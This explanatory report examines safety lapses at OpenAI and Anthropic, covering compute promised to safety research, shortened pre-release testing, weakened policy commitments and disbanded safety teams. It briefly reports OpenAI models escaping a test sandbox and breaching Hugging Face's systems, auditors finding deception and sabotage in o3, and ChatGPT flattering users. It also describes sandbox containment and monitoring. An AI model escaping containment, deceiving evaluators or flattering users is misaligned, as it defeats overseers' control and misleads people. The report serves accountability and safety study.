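# Documented safety lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

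## The two companies, their safety promises and the evidence about lapses

OpenAI and Anthropic are AI companies based in San Francisco. They build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, and sell access to them, mostly through the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies have long held that such models could do serious harm, and have publicly promised to take specific precautions. They broke some of those promises and rewrote others. In 2026, some of OpenAI's models also escaped the test environment meant to contain them.

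### Two standalone developers

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founding statement said that because its research was "free from financial obligations", it could concentrate on doing people good (OpenAI, 2015). Donors had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Costs soon outgrew that plan. In 2019 the non-profit set up a for-profit subsidiary. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that business has been a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its shareholders) controlled by the non-profit. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The company's shares do not yet trade publicly, and a listing has slipped to the first half of 2027, according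 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the board. The company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

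OpenAI and Anthropic are both standalone developers, meaning AI companies that are not divisions of a larger technology group. An integrated developer, such as Google or Meta, builds frontier models and also owns a large cloud, chip, advertising or consumer business. The distinction is based on corporate control and says little about funding. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business in October 2025, slightly more than the 26% held by OpenAI's non-profit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes the two companies were expected to hold after Anthropic's listing, in shares that generally carry no vote. Investors can also have influence without votes. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors,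 customers, distributors and competitors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to do without their very large partners.

### What the companies promised

Five safeguards run through the public promises of one or both companies:

1. Resources for safety research: staff and computing power that a company reserves for learning how to keep its models under control.
2. Testing before release, by the company's own teams and by external evaluators, which are outside bodies such as the research group METR or the UK AI Security Institute.
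3. Staff who can raise concerns, inside the company or in public, without losing money or their jobs.
4. Written limits on what the company will train or release, and under which conditions.
5. Bodies, such as a board or a trust, that can overrule management.

The safety promises depend on one another. A written limit does little if nobody has time to run the tests, and a board can hardly overrule a decision if the staff who know about the problem are afraid to describe it.

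Containment became a sixth in 2026, because of AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code, open web pages and log in to other systems. Containment means confining the model to a sealed-off computing environment (a "sandbox") and watching what it does there. Earlier promises mostly concerned release. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI undertook not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. But a model that can break into computers is dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. One OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while it was still unreleased, so a check at release would have come too late. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was listing containment in sandboxes as its safeguard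 for the research stage, which comes before internal use and public release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves use. OpenAI could otherwise use that capacity for research or sell it to customers.

### How a safety framework works

The written limits are in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on them. METR's *Common Elements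 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Because these companies have frameworks too, any difference between them and the standalone developers has to lie in what the frameworks require and whether the companies follow them.

A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, tests a new model before release on laboratory problems that defeat most people without specialist training. Its framework sets a capability threshold in advance, which the model crosses if it could give a novice substantial help towards a weapon. The developer must then add filters that catch dangerous requests and answers, and tighten security around the model's weights, the files of numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. It releases the model only if these safeguards work. Otherwise it waits, which is the most costly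 part of the policy because competitors go on selling.

Every step leaves room for judgement, and the developer makes most of the judgements. A low score may reflect a weak test rather than a weak model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its early tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make many attempts or reason step by step. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has also argued, as Williams and Freund relate, that developers have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed a threshold when crossing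 it triggers very burdensome measures, or even a pause.

Outsiders learn of all this mainly through the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Because developers write these reports about their own models, the work of external evaluators matters.

OpenAI's framework went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines its two levels. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated Critical could open up new ones. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time the company had rated a model Critical. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra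 could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of the rating, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. The framework worked roughly as intended in this case, but it was becoming outdated. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of it dates back to 2023, and OpenAI was by then rewriting it.

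### Three kinds of lapse

"Safety lapse" can mean three things, and people often confuse them when arguing about these companies. A company may fail to keep a promise. It may weaken a safeguard, usually by changing the text that describes it. Or a safeguard may be in place as promised but fail in use.

One small example of an unkept promise is Anthropic's. Its first policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late. The largest example of weakening is also Anthropic's. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It did this openly and gave its reasons, so it did not break the promise that day, but it removed the protection the promise had offered. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was a failure in use. OpenAI's *Democratic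 governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged that, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to both companies.

The difference matters because one kind of lapse can turn into another. Anthropic responded to the three-day delay by lengthening the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. The argument is reasonable, but the change means that conduct which broke the old rule would comply with the new one, and someone counting only broken promises would see an improvement. A company that promises little, or revises its promises often, can avoid breaking any while its safeguards weaken. Failures in use are harder to erase by changing a rule, though outsiders may never hear of them.

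### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for these lapses varies a good deal in strength.

A company's own admission is the strongest evidence that a lapse happened. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI stated that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other uses in which models had tools. A company's judgment of how much a lapse mattered is less reliable, because the company has a stake in the answer. When Anthropic listed its shortfalls from 2024, it added that every one of them had posed minimal risk.

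Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online, several with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows each change. The May 2025 redline shows that the company removed sophisticated insiders from the range of attackers its stronger security standard has to keep out. Anthropic called the revision minor, but readers can check the redline and disagree. A policy document cannot establish whether the company did what it had written.

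Named testimony is a first-hand account that someone gives under their own name. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in a blog post that the move away from implied commitments to pause was the biggest change in the new version. Readers know Karnofsky's role and can take it into account, and other people can respond. Some have done so, and Williams and Freund note that critics think the old commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Named witnesses put their reputations at risk but may have seen only part of the events.

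When a journalist relies on anonymous sources, readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of who was in a position to know. They may have little other evidence, as a dispute from August 2026 shows. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Without a document or a named witness, the claim deserves no more weight than an anonymous report. Both sides might be describing the same reorganisation in different words.

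Such a report is more credible when several people confirm it, but not in proportion to their number. Suppose six employees tell a reporter that managers cut short a safety test. All six may have heard it from one colleague or at one meeting, so the report may rest on a single observation. They may also agree that the test was short but disagree about why, and readers may not be able to tell this from the published sentence. Nobody outside can question them. The company, by contrast, has the schedules, messages and test results, and it has strong commercial and legal reasons not to exaggerate its own failings. When it admits a lapse, it does so against its own interest and with access to the full record, and others can later hold it to its wording. After an anonymous report, it can still deny the facts, or accept them and dispute the description.

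Anonymous reports are still useful. They are often the first evidence of a lapse, and some lapses would never become public without them, particularly where staff have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. A history based only on admissions would include only what the companies chose to disclose.

### The question of independence

Does independence from a large parent company make an AI developer safer? If it did, what would the records of OpenAI and Anthropic look like?

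There are reasonable arguments for both answers. In favour of standalone developers, OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that an organisation that owes nobody a financial return can put safety first. A standalone developer also has no parent company with an advertising or cloud business to protect, and it can write a public purpose into its charter. But it has no other business to fund it, so it must keep raising money and selling its newest models, and a competitor's lead may put more pressure on it than on Google. Anthropic gave a version of this reason when it dropped its commitment to pause, saying that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and less careful companies might take the lead.

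If independence protects safety, the companies should have kept even their most demanding promises. They would have delayed releases when tests ran late, and their boards would occasionally have stopped a chief executive. Lapses should also be rarer or milder than at integrated developers. There is some evidence that OpenAI will delay work for safety. In the summer of 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 18 its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But the pause came after the breach of Hugging Face, so it is better evidence of how the company reacts to a failure than of how well it prevents one.

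Differences in disclosure also make it hard to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the integrated developers. A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet about them, and much of what is known about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their own disclosures.

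## Staff and computing power promised to safety research at OpenAI

OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety resources on July 5, 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company would put 20% of its existing computing power into the work of a new alignment team. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team would concentrate on "superintelligence", a future AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem, but the team lasted ten months.

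### The plan and the promise

OpenAI's usual training methods relied on people judging a model's behaviour, and the company argued that people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves. The team would therefore try to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. This required a training method in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, as well as ways to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its inner workings. The researchers would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their techniques caught them.

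Research like this is expensive because it needs a lot of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Testing whether a weaker model can control a stronger one requires running both, usually many times. The Superalignment team published one such experiment in December 2023. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's remark on Twitter about the promise, that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

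The announcement worded the promise in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI offered 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", without specifying a period. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could have counted compute that teams other than Superalignment used on the problem, though commentators have usually described the promise as a pledge to that team.

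### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company never delivered it, citing about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for extra GPU time, known as "flex" compute.

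According to these sources, the team received far less than the promised 20% in its quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

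Five sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments over its share of compute. A sixth source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

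If the shortage began with the crisis, Sutskever's absence explains much of it. If it began immediately, OpenAI was giving the team less compute than it had promised even while its chief scientist was running the team, which reflects worse on the company. Both accounts may be partly right, because the team could have started with too little and then received less. All the sources said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Their disagreement about when the shortage began makes that claim a little more credible, since it suggests that they were not all repeating one colleague's story.

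### Leike's resignation and the company's reply

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's posts on X the same day he made them. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months. Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

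OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Many researchers would defend that choice, because it is hard to run experiments on a system that does not exist. The reply did not address the complaint about compute, and Kahn reports no comment from either man on the 20%.

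Leike posted under his own name and was the person best placed to know. His posts support the claim of a shortage but do not establish its size. The only evidence of its size comes from the anonymous sources, and OpenAI has neither published a figure nor admitted to a shortfall.

The law professor Peter Salib drew a broader conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He considered whether the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were clinging to an obsolete division. He found this implausible because either leader could have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable, even at OpenAI. This is a good argument that Leike's alarm was sincere, but it is weaker evidence about the company, which had other safety work under way and may have come to prefer a different method. Salib argued that even so, OpenAI should not have disbanded the team ten months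 after calling the danger existential, especially while its own experts were still worried.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

The difference is large because AI companies' computing capacity grows so fast. If C is the capacity OpenAI could use in one year at the time of the promise, and capacity grows, for illustration, 2.5-fold a year, the company has C in the first year, 2.5C in the second, 6.25C in the third and about 15.6C in the fourth, or roughly 25.4C in all. A fixed grant of 5% of C a year would be only about 0.3% of the company's capacity by the fourth year (0.05 divided by 15.6). The table gives the safety share under four readings.

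| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of C each year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 2% of C for three years, then 14% of C | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 20% of C each year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% of each year's actual capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last reading would mean about 25 times as much computing power as the first. The words "secured to date" rule it out, but they are easy to miss, and Leike himself left them out of his shorthand for the promise in 2023.

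Under the narrowest reading, delay makes the promise easier to keep. OpenAI could give nothing for three years, then provide the entire 20% of C in the fourth, using about 1.3% of that year's capacity. The researchers would get the same number of computations as they would have earlier, but experiments on the newest models would probably need far more by then. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could in principle still argue that it has time left.

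If OpenAI promised the team 20% of C each year and the sources are right, it broke that promise. If it promised 5% a year, the team was entitled to only about 4% of C over its ten months. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI provided even that much.

A few more details would have made the promise checkable. Suppose OpenAI had 100 million GPU-hours a year in July 2023. It could have promised alignment research at least 20 million GPU-hours, on a stated type of chip, in each of the next four years. It would have had to define which projects counted and say whether unused hours carried over to the next quarter. It would also have had to prevent managers from reducing the hours in each quarterly budget. Someone outside the research leadership would have had to publish the total each year, even if the original team no longer existed.

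### The teams that followed

Researchers kept leaving after May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team who had quit over safety, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". His count is an estimate and depends on whom he included.

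In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced the closure and his own resignation. The team's economists would move under OpenAI's chief economist, and the other members would join various teams. Brundage said he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he would have more impact outside the company. OpenAI offered to support that work. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, though he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

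Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had set up the month before. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that the change came as OpenAI was spreading safety and mission-related work across its research and product groups.

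Mission Alignment and Superalignment did different jobs, though critics often list them together. According to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. OpenAI lost little or no technical research by closing it. Superalignment was a much greater loss, and AGI Readiness probably was too.

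In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. A later report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team is disputed. The company had advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro, whom it hired from Anthropic, held the job for about five months before moving to the narrower subject of AI that improves itself.

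The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This is consistent with the Financial Times's earlier report that senior staff in existing teams were taking over these subjects.

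### Whether safety staff work better inside other teams

OpenAI's reorganisations can be defended on the grounds that engineers may never read warnings written by safety specialists in a separate department. Specialists who work alongside the people building the model learn about problems sooner and can fix them before release. The Next Web points out that many security departments have made the same change for this reason. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment while the company still had a central preparedness team, so having a separate team did not guarantee safety. OpenAI did slow its work on Astra in August 2026, after the reorganisations.

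The defence works well for some kinds of safety work. People who test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or who build filters for dangerous requests, need access to the model and influence over its engineers. But Superalignment's entire subject was controlling systems that may be years away, and a product manager has little reason to use GPU time on that. Such research needs a budget that people working to release dates cannot take.

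An embedded specialist may also report to the person in charge of a launch that a bad result would delay, which could make it harder to object. OpenAI's current arrangement partly addresses this because the leaders for each risk report to Jain, but Jain's own teams report to an executive who is also responsible for research.

If embedding had preserved the work, the people who moved should have been able to continue it. The best evidence comes from Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell told the jury staff could look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. This is the experience of one person, called as a witness by Musk's lawyers. The report's dates are also unreliable, since it puts the end of Superalignment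 in late 2024, months too late. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity. Campbell's account of her own choices is still useful, and it is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate of how many others had left. OpenAI could rebut both by showing how much long-term safety research it did before and after each change.

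### What the companies disclose in 2026

The only figure OpenAI has published is the roughly 20% overhead for monitoring its AI agents. This is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored activity, so it is very different from the 2023 promise. Monitoring would take 2% of OpenAI's total compute if the monitored activity made up a tenth of that total, and 10% if it made up half. The company did not disclose the proportion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring is also valuable for catching bad behaviour in today's models, but it does not replace research on how to align later ones.

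OpenAI has made only general statements about the resources it gives safety research. It wrote in August that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its newly secured computing environments, while many other projects stayed paused. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of its safety staff, the share of its total compute that they use, or what became of its 2023 promise.

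Anthropic names its research teams, including Alignment, Interpretability (which studies how models work internally) and the Frontier Red Team (which examines what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems). But like OpenAI, it does not appear to have published how many people work on them or how much computing power they get, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two companies devotes more of its resources to safety research.

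## The time allowed for testing before release

Safety staff need time to test a model before the company releases it. OpenAI's outside testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Two years later, some testers said they had only days with o3, a more capable model. OpenAI accepts that it now tests faster, but argues that its testing has become more efficient. The strength of that argument depends on which parts of testing can be done faster.

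### How companies test a model

Some of the testing is automated. Staff run fixed sets of prompts through the new model, and a program called an autograder marks the answers. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes four such sets for a model from 2024. One consists of toxic conversations from a public collection of a million ChatGPT exchanges. Another contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. The autograder checks whether the model gave an unsafe answer or refused a question it should have answered. Once a company has the prompts, it can rerun them on every new version with little extra work.

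Automated tests only catch problems that people have already thought of. OpenAI therefore also put o1 through external red teaming, in which outside experts attack the model to see what they can get it to do. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, is slow because the expert has to learn the model's quirks, try many approaches and often build a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A more demanding method is fine-tuning, which here means further training a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself. This requires a custom dataset and usually specialist help.

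External evaluators do similar work, but they depend on the company for access and have to set up their own tests. If anyone finds a problem, the company changes the model or adds a filter, then tests again in case the fix failed or broke something else.

A short testing period mostly reduces the time for expert attacks, fine-tuning and outside evaluations, and hardly affects automated tests. It also leaves little time to fix a problem and test again. Staff who find a serious problem two days before a launch have to ask for a postponement, which is harder than asking for a change in the second month of a six-month testing period.

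### From six months to a few days

The Financial Times (2023) reported that OpenAI recruited outside experts who probed GPT-4 over six months. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. GPT-4 suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and then found a place to make it. The findings allowed OpenAI to block such answers before the public release.

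GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three anonymous sources said members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

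A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests. He said this was long enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. He also said the team had carried out practice runs in the weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities. In April, he said, it had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

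The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its release date without releasing a model that had failed. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI has therefore come close to admitting that the tests were short, and only its own judgement supports the claim that they were adequate.

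Nine months later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had recently had "just days" to test new models. According to TechBriefly (2025), the article's eight anonymous sources were all OpenAI staff or outside testers. OpenAI was preparing to release o3 the following week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person testing o3 who said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, called the change "reckless", and blamed it on demand for the product. OpenAI replied that automating some tests had allowed it to shorten testing.

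| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About six months | The period in which outside experts probed the model | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | The Preparedness Framework evaluations | Three anonymous sources, confirmed by a member of the team |
| o3 (2025) | "Just days" | The time some staff and outside testers had | Eight anonymous sources |

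These figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI cut one fixed procedure from 180 days to five. White and his colleagues were exploring a new kind of system, while the GPT-4o team was running tests it had planned in advance. OpenAI may also have been testing versions of o3 internally long before the outside testers received theirs. Even so, testers of both GPT-4o and o3 said they had too little time.

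### What a short window can miss

A person familiar with the work on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team working at the same pace would have missed them if it had stopped after a week.

Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular problem each day and take 60 days on average to find it. Their chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 11% for one week and 95% for six months. To have a 95% chance within a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. Real testing is less regular than this model assumes, since people find the obvious problems early and may never find others.

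The account concerns one model and comes from one anonymous person. The GPT-4 testers were also working out their methods as they went, which probably took up some of those two months, and later teams could reuse what they had learned.

### What outside evaluators said

METR tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before their release in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said publicly that it had tested them "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort. This gives the anonymous testers' complaint about time support from a named source, though METR did not call the release reckless. METR also said that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

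Other external auditors found signs of deception and sabotage in o3 and warned that traditional tests could no longer reliably detect such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. If they are right, allowing more days for the same tests would only partly solve the problem.

Evaluations can also be short without a company deadline, because evaluators have few staff and many models to examine. When METR examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each and warned that better scaffolds might make them much more capable. Anyone can download those models, so METR did not have to finish before a launch.

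By late 2026 Anthropic was giving some evaluators much more access. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people working inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. In principle, evaluators inside the company can start testing a model before a nearly final version is ready. This description of the access comes from Anthropic, and the evaluators' own accounts of what they could see, and how early, would be better evidence.

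### Older versions, special versions and a missing system card

Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers often work on an intermediate version, or checkpoint. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

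OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* disclosed that the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025. All the other evaluations used the released model. OpenAI described the later changes as small and judged that the earlier results still held. This is plausible, and the disclosure was good practice, but OpenAI did not repeat the tests that depend on people, which are the hardest to repeat quickly. In an earlier post, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi asked whether OpenAI had run the tests in the o1 card on the full o1 that customers received.

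A separate complaint is that OpenAI has done too little testing of fine-tuned versions of its models. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that ordinary tests underestimate the risk. A model that does poorly at designing a biological weapon might do much better after training on that task, so testing the trained version shows something closer to the worst case. Adler praised OpenAI as the only company he found to have promised such tests, but he found only limited evidence that it had run them. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models.

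OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. That reply is weak because the requirement came from OpenAI's own promise to run the tests. If it did not run them, it broke that promise. It may have run some without publishing them, but then its documentation was less open than it said.

In April 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A full report may add little if a new model is no more capable than one the company has already examined for catastrophic risks, but businesses also need to know about everyday weaknesses. Jurinčić, a researcher at the security company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference between frontier models and others. He expected many businesses to move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's marketing compared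 the two. His team needed four to five hours to write security instructions that worked well with GPT-4.1, and he thought less specialised customers would reuse their old ones.

Without the card, customers lacked the usual means of checking whether OpenAI had run the tests, though its absence does not show that OpenAI skipped them. Google was also late with a safety report at the time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

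### The case for faster tests

Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The argument about automation is partly persuasive. A program can test a model on thousands of questions overnight and grade the answers, which a company releasing a new version every few weeks could hardly do by hand. Automation also makes it easier to repeat tests on the final version, which would partly address the complaint about checkpoints.

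Faster testing helps much less with dangers that nobody has anticipated. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT began flattering users and encouraging delusions. Adler argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI had not caught this because it had not run the right tests. Running the same tests faster, or for another month, would not have helped. Someone had to think of the problem and write a test for it, and people are more likely to do that when they have time to explore a model.

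OpenAI published its Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that neither o3 nor o4-mini had reached the High threshold in any category. This is reassuring only if the tests drew out most of what the models could do, and METR doubted that its own tests had done so. However, none of the reports about o3 identifies any harm that a longer test would have prevented. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI accepted more uncertainty, but gives little indication of whether the release was dangerous.

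OpenAI knows which of GPT-4's dangers took the red team two months to find, so it could test its own argument by running its current automated tests on the original GPT-4 and counting how many of those dangers the tests find in a week. For each new model, it could also publish the dates testing began and ended and the version each group of testers received.

### Anthropic's testing times

Anthropic does not appear to publish how long it tests each model, so there are no figures to compare with OpenAI's. One episode suggests that it has faced similar pressure. In mid-February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards the next model could help people create biological weapons. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own. The staff took their warning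 to the person who could act on it, as they should have, but such a serious question was still unresolved very late in the process.

Nor would a long window prove that Anthropic's tests were good, since the company later found that its pre-release audits had missed serious misbehaviour.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a fixed wait of 14 days between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Researchers can study the model during the wait. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day wait applies only to this internal use and doesn't set a minimum time for testing before release.

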